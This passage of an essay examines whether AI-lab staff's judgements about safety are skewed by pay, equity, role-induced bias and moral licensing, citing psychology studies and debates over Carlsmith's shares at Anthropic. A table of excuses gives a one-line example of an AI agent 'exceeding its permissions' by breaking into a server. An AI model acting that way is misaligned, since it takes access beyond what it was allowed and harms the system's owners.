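Other experiments are harder to explain this way. In a 1976 study that Kunda describes, people learned that they would go on a date with one of three strangers, then watched a recording of the three talking. They liked their future date more than the other two, although the researchers had made the match. In the wiggle room experiment, everyone knew the odds were even and looking was free. Different starting beliefs can't explain why so many people didn't look, though inattention might.

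Motivated reasoning probably happens, but outsiders can't identify it just by watching someone dismiss an argument. An Anthropic employee who rejects the tenth critical essay of the year may be protecting herself, or the first nine may have been poor. A campaigner who dismisses every safety paper from a lab may likewise have good or bad reasons. Ballantyne (2015) recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam, after patient argument failed to settle a dispute with his colleague Robert Nozick, attributed what he saw as Nozick's error to a "complex of emotions and judgments", though Nozick could presumably have said something similar about Putnam.

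Fiery Cushman, who studied philosophers with Schwitzgebel, has also argued that rationalising can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms often lead people to act well without knowing why. When they later ask themselves what beliefs would have made the act sensible, their answer may be wrong about why they acted but still identify a good reason for the act. A researcher who stays at a lab out of habit might realise, while inventing a justification, that she is the only person both the security and alignment teams trust. That could be an excellent reason to stay, even though it had never occurred to her.

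Looking for the reasons behind an instinct helps only if the instinct is based on experience. A chess player's instincts come from thousands of games she won or lost, so she can learn something by examining them. A researcher gets similar feedback about which experiments tend to work. But nobody has had repeated experience of whether working at an AI company prevents human extinction, so the researcher's instincts on that question aren't based on such feedback.

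### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura was interested in how people with ordinary moral standards do harm without feeling guilty. He thought they usually keep their standards and switch off the self-criticism that would normally enforce them, and called this moral disengagement. He listed eight ways of doing it. Seven have a fairly obvious counterpart at AI companies:

| Mechanism | What someone at a lab might say | When it would be fair |
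|---|---|---|
| Citing a worthy purpose | "We're doing this so that AI goes well" | The work makes that more likely |
| Using mild language | "The agent exceeded its permissions" (it broke into a server) | The listeners know what happened |
| Comparing oneself with someone worse | "Our rivals are more reckless" | They are, and helping this company reduces the danger |
| Passing responsibility upwards | "I only advise on releases" | She gave honest advice and couldn't do more |
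| Spreading responsibility around | "Someone else would do my job" | The replacement would do as much harm |
| Playing down the consequences | "It will probably be fine" | The evidence supports a low estimate |
| Blaming critics or victims | "The critics don't understand the technology" | They have made a mistake that matters |

The eighth, dehumanising the victims, has no clear equivalent here, because the potential victims of extinction include the staff and their children.

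In *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009), White, Bandura and Bero looked for these mechanisms in companies whose products or working conditions damaged people's health. They coded internal documents and public statements about research from four industries: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a chemical used to make plastic) and businesses whose dust caused silicosis, a lung disease. Each industry used all but one of the mechanisms.

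This shows that people in quite different harmful industries make much the same excuses. But all four industries were harmful, so the study can't show how often people in a harmless one would say similar things. Vaccine manufacturers, for example, also claim a worthy purpose, compare side effects with the disease and complain that their critics misunderstand the science.

An argument can use the mechanisms on the list and still be true. A surgeon about to amputate a leg may say that she is saving the patient's life, call the amputation a procedure, point out that gangrene would be worse and add that the hospital's specialists agreed. She has used four of the mechanisms, and she is probably still right to operate. Opponents of AI companies use the mechanisms too. A campaigner may justify exaggeration by citing the survival of humanity, compare himself favourably with people who take the labs'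 money, and call those people sell-outs.

The tobacco companies were condemned for publicly disputing the link between smoking and cancer while their own scientists accepted it. That charge doesn't fit Hubinger and Marks, who have been open about the risk of extinction. They could still be using the other mechanisms, especially the comparison with rivals, but anyone who says so has to show that the comparison is wrong.

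## Whether pay and equity discredit a belief

Critics often skip that step and point to the money. Frontier AI companies pay their staff very well, so an employee's belief that her company does good seems to be poor evidence that it does. This is a debunking argument, an argument for trusting a belief less because of what caused it.

The sums are large. In 2025, a commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, and many employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so someone who finds a serious flaw in a model this winter may have to report it while much of her wealth depends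 on the share price.

### Causes and reasons

Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, Kahane points out, it is no objection to what Marx wrote. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic only because Anthropic pays him commits the same fallacy.

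But Kahane thinks the origin of a belief does sometimes matter. A person who learns that she formed a belief by flipping a coin should stop relying on it. He gives debunking arguments two premises:

- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth.

In this case, the critic has to show that pay explains why an employee thinks her company does good, and that pay would have led her to think so even if the company did harm.

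The causal premise is hard to establish. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. Likewise, a researcher might never have thought much about Anthropic if it hadn't offered her a job. Pay would completely discredit her belief only if it made her hold that belief whatever the facts were, like the doting mother in Kahane's example, who would admire her son whatever he did. Zarkesh lost confidence in Anthropic while it was still paying him, so pay doesn't have that effect on everyone. It could still have some influence, which would be a reason to trust employees less but not to ignore them.

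Even a successful debunking argument would show only that the employee isn't justified in her belief. It wouldn't show that the company does harm, and someone else could still check her argument and find it sound.

This reply fails when the argument ultimately rests on an intuition, because readers cannot check an intuition. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He reported this feeling after deciding to work there, which is a fair reason to give it less weight than the rest of his post.

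People often make the accusation by saying "you just believe that because you work there". In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of thinking his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes his belief, but it is also a good reason for it. An employee who thinks Anthropic is careful because she works there could also have a good reason for her belief, if working there let her see it make careful decisions.

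### Three ways a job and a belief can go together

Employees may think well of their company because they already did before they joined. Suppose one in five AI researchers thinks a company does good, and the company hires only from that group. All its staff will then approve of it, even though the job hasn't changed anyone's mind and the company may be terrible.

Kahane repeats a similar point about philosophers. Nearly all of them think that Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which could give people any pleasant experience they wanted, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of them become philosophers, so the agreement among professionals is weaker evidence than it seems. This doesn't mean that any particular philosopher reasoned badly. Likewise, each employee of a company that attracts believers may have thought the matter through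 before there was any money in it.

The job may also change what people believe, and the debunking argument depends on this. Or employees may know more because they see unreleased models and hear how managers make decisions. In that case, their opinion deserves more weight than an outsider's.

We can't tell these explanations apart by surveying staff. The clean way to test whether a role changes beliefs is to assign people to it at random. AI companies don't hire at random, but law teachers can randomly assign students to sides of a case.

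Practising lawyers tend to be too optimistic about their own cases, though this could be because they choose which side to work for. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning law students to roles in a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. Afterwards, 391 students predicted how the real court would rule. More than half of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The share among students who had played judges was in between.

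Most of these students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. They hadn't chosen their side and all had the same materials, so the role must have caused the difference. Spamann also reminded some of them to answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect.

The gap was smaller in a class that had received its roles five days earlier. That class also had more to read, so the comparison isn't a fair test of time, but it doesn't support the idea that the bias keeps growing, or that several years at a lab must create far more of it than 40 minutes in a classroom.

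### What pay does to testimony

How much a statement should change our beliefs depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that someone would say it if it were true divided by the probability that they would say it if it were false. Multiplying our original odds that it is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

The following example uses invented numbers and starts with even odds that a company does good:

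| Who says "this company does good" | If it's true | If it's false | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it's true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unpaid judge | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| A paid employee | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |

The judge's statement raises the odds ninefold, while the employee's raises them only by half. The employee needn't be lying, since the 60 percent could result from pay affecting her judgement or, just as easily, from the company hiring people who already admired it. If she has unusually good information, the figure should be lower and her statement would be stronger evidence.

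Hearing from more employees adds less evidence when their opinions aren't independent. If ten employees reached their opinions independently, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total. But they have the same employer, many of the same friends and much of the same information. If they are all just repeating what they hear from colleagues, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one employee's opinion.

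All this applies to taking an employee's word for something. If she publishes a way of catching deceptive models, other researchers can test it, and her salary has no bearing on whether it works. Her pay matters again if part of the argument depends on trusting her, for example if she says she has seen reassuring results she can't describe. Her pay may also affect which arguments she presents, so readers should look for any she left out.

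### Whether interests change honest judgements

The 60 percent in the example is made up, but psychologists and economists have measured how much a personal stake affects people who are trying to be accurate.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had students act as the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, in which the plaintiff sought $100,000. Both sides read the same documents and predicted the award made by a judge who had read them too. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice defendants'. In their own version of the experiment, students earned money or course credit for accurate predictions, but the two sides' predictions still differed by about $22,000, compared with the judge's actual award of $30,560.

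Warning people about the bias didn't reduce it. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Having them list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, which fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

These were students, but professionals can be biased too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors five difficult accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. No money depended on their answers, and they had good reason to be careful. Their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed after a criminal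 conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a second experiment, 56 people advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to independent experts' figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Some advisers received a flat fee and others earned more if their client got a better price, but the bias did not differ significantly between the two groups. Taking a side seems to have biased the advisers more than the financial incentive did.

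The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

The result about pay roughly fits dissonance theory, but it is weak evidence about AI companies because each group had only about nine advisers and only a few dollars were at stake. No randomized experiment has tested how receiving $10 million in shares affects researchers' beliefs. The experiment does suggest that a safety researcher who turned down her shares could still be biased by being on the company's side.

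The bias can also outlast the role. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner had people act as prosecutors or defence lawyers. The participants' predictions still favoured their old side after the role had ended, even when they expected a substantial reward for accuracy. Someone who leaves a lab therefore doesn't become neutral immediately, and the same is presumably true of a campaigner who goes to work for one.

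None of these people had to be corrupt. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their realising it.

The best evidence about large sums comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 manufacturer-funded studies to find the same.

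The manufacturers' studies did at least as well on the standard checks for bias. Selection may again explain some of the difference, since companies pay to test products they already expect to work. But the conclusions of their studies were also less likely to match the results, and selection doesn't explain that very well. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

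Similarly, an AI company's report on its own model could favour a release through its choice of tests and the wording of its summary, even if every test is sound.

### Why admitting the conflict may not help

A common remedy is to disclose the conflict, as Carlsmith did. It isn't clear how much this helps.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Disclosing this incentive led those advisers to exaggerate more, and people didn't discount the biased advice as much as they should have. Some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, while others may have felt free to do so because they had given fair warning.

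People don't discount enough partly because they tend to trust their own advisers. Cain explains in a dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that patients often accept that payments influence doctors in general, but few can imagine that payments influence their own doctor. Someone who has followed Carlsmith's writing for years may feel much the same about him. His openness could even make readers trust him more. It would be reasonable for them to think him more honest, but his openness wouldn't make him any less biased.

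Later experiments have produced mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Disclosure would then be least useful against honest bias, which seems the most likely kind among safety staff. Readers are still better off knowing about the shares, as long as they don't assume that disclosure has dealt with the problem.

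### The argument about Carlsmith's shares

Carlsmith's decision to accept equity started an argument in the LessWrong comments on his post. One commenter thought that anyone evaluating Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or release was unsafe. The commenter later said that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are ambiguous, and that evidence about AI risk will probably be ambiguous in any given case.

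An Anthropic employee replied that holding shares hardly affected their decisions and was worthwhile because of the good the money could do. They couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares while arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there.

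The employee agreed that outsiders should take this possibility seriously. They thought they were biased by their social circle, their secure and prestigious job, and their wish not to hurt people's feelings, and that the shares added only "a tiny tiny fraction" to that bias.

In experiments by Moore and colleagues, taking a side mattered more than how advisers were paid, which fits the employee's ranking. But the advisers greatly underestimated their own bias, so the employee can't settle the matter by introspection. Another commenter sensibly suggested that people turn down the shares and also make an explicit plan for resisting their friends' influence.

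Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real and described two ways it could do harm. Owning shares might distort what someone believes about safety, and it might also give her a reason to do the wrong thing even if she sees the facts clearly. Suppose she owns $10 million in shares and a safety delay would lower the price by 5 percent. The delay would cost her $500,000, so she might not ask for it even if she believed it was necessary. Carlsmith pointed out that a cash salary can have a similar effect on someone who is afraid of annoying her employer.

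He wasn't sure what rule would be best for everyone. A company could remove much of the conflict of interest by paying safety staff the same total amount entirely in cash. But if safety staff were expected to give up their shares without replacement, they would earn far less than capabilities staff, and some good researchers might choose capabilities work instead. This is a reasonable objection to expecting individuals to give up pay, but not to companies replacing shares with cash.

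Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up later if that seemed right. He receives the shares only if he stays long enough, so they give him a reason to stay as well as a reason to want Anthropic to do well. If the shares rise in value while he waits, his conflict of interest will grow and the shares will be harder to give up.

### Giving the money away

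People who plan to donate their shares may feel that the conflict of interest no longer applies to them. Many of them are probably sincere. Pollard reports that Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, recalls that he and Amodei discussed which charities could do the most good when they shared a car as doctoral students.

All seven Anthropic founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the shares' initial sale price. The pledge is voluntary and can be revoked (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Anthropic also matches employees' donations. According to an employee in the discussion of Carlsmith's post, it matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter.

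Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and donates half. Anthropic adds $15 million, so charities receive $20 million and she keeps $5 million. If the share price falls by 10 percent before she donates, she loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million.

Her donation makes her less likely to be acting out of greed, but it leaves her with a large stake in the company's success. It could even make the conflict of interest worse, because someone who would give up half a million dollars for a safer release might hesitate to take $2 million away from malaria prevention. Hesitating isn't necessarily a mistake, since the malaria money matters too, but it means that donating doesn't guarantee neutral judgement about the company.

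### Warnings that go against the speaker's interest

Pay that makes praise less informative can make criticism more informative. In the early 1990s, stock analysts issued about six recommendations to buy for every one to sell, and by the end of the decade the ratio was 50 to 1. Many analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies they were rating, so investors could learn very little from a recommendation to buy but would have had good reason to take a recommendation to sell seriously. Cain recounts that 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron still recommended buying its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

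The same can be true of AI companies. Suppose a loyal employee would have a 2 percent chance of calling her company harmful if it did good, and a 40 percent chance if it did harm. Her calling it harmful would multiply the odds that it does harm by 20, while the same statement from the unpaid judge would multiply them by only 9.

Hubinger's and Marks's warnings look like statements of this kind, since companies don't usually want their staff to say the product could kill everyone. The reply is that such warnings are good for business, because they make the technology sound powerful. If employees would issue the warnings whether or not they believed them, the warnings would be no evidence about the danger.

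This reply is somewhat convincing when the message is only that AI will be extremely powerful, which investors may like to hear. It is much less convincing as an explanation of Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or of colleagues' calls for the industry to slow down, because a company seeking good publicity would probably avoid both. The statements may have helped Anthropic anyway, but that wouldn't show they were made for that purpose.

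The warnings are therefore fairly good evidence that these employees believe AI is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that working at Anthropic reduces the danger. Anthropic's own case for existing depends on AI being dangerous and on its rivals being less careful, so someone can want to believe in both the danger and the company. Carlsmith admits that he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good for the world. His admission is more informative about whether working there reduces the danger, because he is doubting the company's value.

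### Critics and non-profits

Kahane notes that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. Critics of AI companies have interests too: a campaigner's salary may depend on donors who think the companies are reckless, and a writer's readers may have subscribed for that view. These critics usually earn much less than lab employees, but people in the experiments became biased simply by taking a side, so a low salary isn't much protection against bias.

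Non-profits can have conflicts of interest in either direction. Pollard describes charities in fields from global health to animal welfare that hope to get some of the new Anthropic money. The philosopher Peter Singer calls it "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. An organisation that expects a large gift from Anthropic's staff has a reason to soften its criticism of the company, while one whose donors want to stop AI development has a reason not to.

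Outside evaluators aren't automatically neutral either. Shah hopes they will be free of the biases he expects in lab employees, but the auditors were more lenient when they merely imagined that the company had hired them. Who chooses the evaluators and who can dismiss them may matter as much as who pays their salaries.

All this is easy to see in other people. Ballantyne examines how often we can reasonably keep a belief by deciding that those who disagree with us are biased. To do that reasonably, we need some reason to think we are less biased than they are, and Babcock's students show how readily people assume this without any.

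Suppose a professional critic would say "this company does harm" 90 percent of the time if the company did harm, and 60 percent of the time if it didn't. Her statement multiplies the odds that the company does good by 60/90, or two-thirds. The paid employee's praise multiplied them by 1.5. The two statements cancel out, so anyone who has heard both still has to examine the arguments behind them.

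## Whether doing safety work makes people more accepting of the company's risks

Apart from pay, doing safety work could itself make a researcher too comfortable with her company, because she might feel she has done her part. Psychologists call it moral licensing when someone does a good deed and then allows herself something she would otherwise have refused to do. At an AI company, this could make the people responsible for assessing a release's risks a little too ready to accept the release.

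### Credit and credentials

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, describe two ways licensing might work. In the first, a good deed earns credit. It lifts people above the level at which they feel comfortably moral, so they can do a bad deed without thinking badly of themselves. In the second, a good deed provides credentials. Because it is evidence of good character, people no longer see the next act as bad.

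Suppose a researcher spends six months teaching a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, and her manager then asks her to agree to a release before another team has finished its tests. She might agree even though she thinks the release is wrong, because she feels she has done enough for one year (moral credit). Or she might conclude that the release isn't reckless, because someone who cares about safety as much as she does wouldn't agree to it if it were (moral credentials).

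Credentials should work best when the two acts are of the same kind and the second is ambiguous. A decision about a release meets both conditions. Credentials would also be harder for her to notice, since she wouldn't feel she was doing anything wrong.

### The Princeton experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported the experiments that made the idea famous. In the first, some Princeton students said whether they agreed with five insulting statements about "most women", such as that most women aren't very clever. A second group judged milder versions about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group judged none. All 200 students then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with builders, and said whether the job suited one sex better.

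Participants rated whether the job suited one sex better on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that sex made no difference and 7 meant that the job suited men much better. Men who had judged the harsh statements, and mostly rejected them, averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the milder versions and 4.6 for men who had judged none. Women's answers hardly differed between the three groups.

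In the second experiment, 132 students chose between five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The best-qualified applicant was a white woman, a Black man or, in the control group, a white man. The students then answered the cement question or a similar one about hiring a police officer in a town with a racist force. Those who had been able to pick a woman or a Black man leaned slightly further towards a white man for the second job than the control group did, with an average of 4.8 compared with 4.4. Both averages were close to neutral.

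Picking the best candidate is very weak evidence of good character, but Monin and Miller remark that people treated "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as if it proved a great deal of virtue. Safety staff can point to much more evidence of their own goodwill.

A third experiment tested whether people wanted to look good to others or to themselves. Some students answered the second question for a different experimenter, who didn't know whom they had picked earlier. They leaned towards a white officer about as much as students who had dealt with only one experimenter (4.8 and 4.9, against 4.2 for the control group). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly reassure people about themselves, but the experiment had only 30 students in three groups.

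### What survived later checks

In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, the typical person who had just done something good would behave worse than about 62 percent of people who hadn't.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed a slightly larger collection. They first corrected some errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that had been entered as more than 3, and got an average effect of 0.27. Then they tried to adjust for unpublished failed studies in two ways. Small published studies tend to report bigger effects than large ones, and the first method uses this pattern to estimate what an extremely large study would find. It gave −0.05, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. The second method estimates how much less likely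 journals are to publish a result that isn't statistically significant, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly failed to match the original results. A 2016 project across many laboratories found licensing among 3,134 people, but with an effect size of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (2014) describes failures to reproduce another well-known result, that people give less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. In *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues repeated the second Princeton experiment with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero in the version about ethnicity, and in the version about gender, people who could first pick a woman became less inclined to favour a man.

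In the broadest check, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (*Moral Licensing*, 2024) picked studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many people. Nearly three-quarters of the original findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 new findings, two showed it (one only marginally), five showed the opposite and 18 showed no clear effect.

Defenders of licensing reasonably answer that it may depend on being watched. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* combines 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After a correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when other people could see what participants did and −0.01 when they couldn't. On this account, people who have earned a good reputation can behave slightly worse without losing it, and online replications fail because nobody is watching. However, the figure for observed participants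 is based on only 11 effects from 546 people. The explanation also fits badly with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which licensing didn't depend on what the audience knew.

If being watched makes moral licensing stronger, it is more likely in an AI lab than in an anonymous online survey, because colleagues know who does safety work and who approved what. A researcher known for caution could approve a doubtful release, and her colleagues would assume she had good reasons. She would then be relying on her reputation, which is different from deceiving herself.

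### When one good deed leads to another

Much older foot-in-the-door studies found the reverse. People who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. For example, Ferguson and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Researchers usually explain this by saying that people form a view of themselves from what they do, and then try to live up to that view.

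Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects from 31,242 people. The consistency effect was 0.44 in foot-in-the-door studies with charitable or helpful requests. The licensing effect was reliable only in studies that measured whether people did something bad, such as cheating, where it was 0.25, and not in studies that measured whether they did less good. No current theory readily explains this pattern.

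If the pattern held for safety staff, a safety success would be more likely to make a researcher do something bad, such as signing a form that says an unsafe model is safe, than to make her stop doing something good, such as objecting to releases.

*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) suggests that people stay consistent when they think about how a good deed connects to their values, and license themselves when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. Some evidence also suggests that good deeds that require sacrifice lead to consistency and easy ones to licensing. Both ideas suggest that a researcher who gave up another career to work on safety, and who sees that work as part of who she is, would become harder to persuade to accept a risky release. A performance review that lists the tests she completed might have the opposite effect. But Donnelly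 and colleagues say that researchers don't understand well when each effect occurs, and consistency was more common than licensing in their own replications.

### The charitable employer

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes and involved imaginary choices. List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, used real workers who didn't know they were in a study. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, the two economists hired people online to transcribe images and paid them part of their wages in advance. Workers could cheat by taking the money and not finishing, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. The firm told some of them that it would donate to UNICEF's education work, and for one group it described the donation as made "on behalf of the workers".

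*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021) reports that 24 percent more workers cheated when the firm advertised its good works. A 2017 draft of the paper, with about twice as many workers, put the figure at 20 percent. According to Chicago Booth's account of the draft, cheating was most common when the firm donated on the workers' behalf, with 30 percent more cheaters than in the control group. The quality of the work people actually did was about the same.

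In a second experiment, the economists donated part of the workers' wages. Cheating rose by 25 percent when they redirected 5 percent of the wage, and by 53 percent when they redirected 29 percent. This is weaker evidence of licensing, because the workers were earning less and may have cheated because they felt underpaid.

The experiment differs from safety work in two ways. The transcribers hadn't done anything good themselves, and they cheated the firm for their own benefit, whereas the worry about safety staff is that they will be too lenient towards their employer at everyone else's expense. A transcriber is more like a capabilities engineer who feels better about her job because her colleagues work on safety. If the result carries over to AI companies, it suggests that a safety team might make other employees more accepting of the company's risks, especially if the company tells everyone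 that safety is a shared effort.

*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which telling online workers about an employer's social responsibility or its ethics code reduced misconduct. Most of the reduction disappeared when workers also learned that the employer was monitoring them, possibly because they felt less trusted. The two experiments are fairly similar, and neither is a good basis for predicting what happens at Anthropic.

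### Safety teams as cover

A safety team could make a company more dangerous even if safety work makes nobody there feel licensed to take risks. People who accuse labs of using safety as cover can point to several plausible ways this could happen. A respected safety team attracts able people who would refuse to work for a company that ignored the danger, and many of them go into capabilities work. Its reports reassure officials and customers that somebody competent is checking. Its research makes models easier to sell, which pays for bigger ones, and Rogero gives this as one of his reasons for not joining. The team also gives executives a good answer when someone asks why they are going so fast. All of this could happen even if everyone involved were honest, and better safety research would provide better cover.

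There is some evidence for the first step. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, economists set up a firm and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 job seekers. Describing the work as socially useful attracted 25 percent more applicants, who were also more productive. Sincerity seems to help too. Chicago Booth reports that workers were more impressed by companies that just gave to charity than by ones that gave after market research had shown it would be good for business. A safety team may therefore do most to make a company's risks seem acceptable when the company sincerely cares about safety.

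The cover that safety work gives a company does harm only if it adds more risk than the work removes. In an invented example, a company without a safety team would release four major models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 3.9 percent. A safety team that halves the risk of each model cuts the total to about 2 percent if the company still releases four. If the team's success lets the company release eight, the total returns to about 3.9 percent, and if it releases ten, the total rises to about 4.9 percent.

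Likewise, a regulator who relaxes because a model is safer isn't making a mistake. The danger is that she relaxes more than the safety work justifies, for example because she has heard that the team is large and includes many famous researchers.

Critics argue that a safety team gives an AI company cover, because without one, good engineers might refuse to join and governments might step in sooner. Defenders usually reply that the company would be worse without the team. This is clearly right if everything else would stay the same, since the company would release the same models with less testing. Whether engineers and governments would act differently is a question of fact, and critics need evidence for their answer as much as defenders do.

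OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team in 2024 partly tests whether safety work makes people more accepting of a company's risks. The company continued to hire, raise money and release stronger models, which suggests that it hadn't needed that team to reassure people about its risks. But it still had other safety staff, and their work may have been reassuring enough.

Safety staff can also make people less accepting of the company's risks. When Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he gave regulators a reason to worry more. A team that regularly says such things, and publishes its failures as well as its successes, gives the company much less protection than one that only reports progress.

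The argument applies more to famous researchers than to little-known ones. A little-known researcher who runs tests contributes work but gives almost no reassurance to outsiders, who won't notice if she leaves. A famous researcher may contribute a lot of both. Carlsmith accepted that his joining Anthropic was partly an endorsement, so he has more reason than a junior colleague to ask how the company benefits from his reputation.

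Evidence could settle much of this, though companies would have to cooperate with some of it.

| What the team might do for the company | When that would be harmful | What would help to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Attract recruits | They speed up capabilities more than they improve safety | Mention the safety team in a random half of adverts for capabilities jobs, and compare who applies |
| Reassure regulators | They relax by more than the risk has fallen | Show officials identical test results, with and without a description of the team, and ask what limits they would set |
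| Justify going faster | The extra speed adds more risk than the safety work removes | Compare release plans from before and after a safety advance |

The last comparison would be the most informative. If a new monitoring method saves a month of testing, the company can use that month for more tests or release the model a month earlier. Its planning documents would show which it chose, and a few dozen such cases would be enough to reveal a pattern.

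### After a safety success

If moral licensing affects individual safety staff, they are likely to object less to risky releases just after a success in their safety work. Nobody appears to have tested this at an AI company.

Counting objections wouldn't be enough to test this, because a success can be a good reason to object less. A researcher who has just fixed a model's worst flaw should be more willing to release it. The test would need a success that is irrelevant to the decision. For example, researchers could check whether people whose interpretability papers had just won praise became more lenient about an unrelated model's cybersecurity risks.

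Comparing safety staff with other employees would be even less useful. Ferguson and colleagues also found that people tend to do more good after doing something bad, by about 0.27 standard deviations. Some people may therefore take up safety work because they feel uneasy about having accepted the company's risks. In that case, the safety work wouldn't have caused their acceptance.

An experiment could avoid both problems. A random half of the participants would describe their best contribution to safety and the other half would describe an ordinary day, and then everyone would judge the same imaginary release. If the true effect is 0.15, as in the 2016 project, the experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. That may be more safety researchers than anyone could recruit. A smaller study could still rule out a large effect, which would matter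 most.

The claim that safety staff go easy on their employers because the work makes them feel virtuous relies on an effect that psychologists have had trouble reproducing even in its original form. If people instead try to be consistent, those who have just thought about their contribution to safety should be stricter. The evidence so far gives no strong reason to expect either result.

The same test would be worth running on people outside the companies. A campaigner who gave up a lab salary on principle might feel that this proves his integrity, so he needn't check a damaging story about his old employer very carefully.

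## How former staff say their reasons changed

Zarkesh wrote that he saw the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left Anthropic. Very few other former employees of AI companies say anything similar. Most say they had good reasons to stay until the company or the technology changed, or until they found somewhere more useful to work. They may be right, in which case their former colleagues can learn something from them about when to leave. But people who have just resigned also have a motive to believe this account, because it justifies both the years they stayed and their decision to leave.

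### Losing trust in OpenAI's leaders

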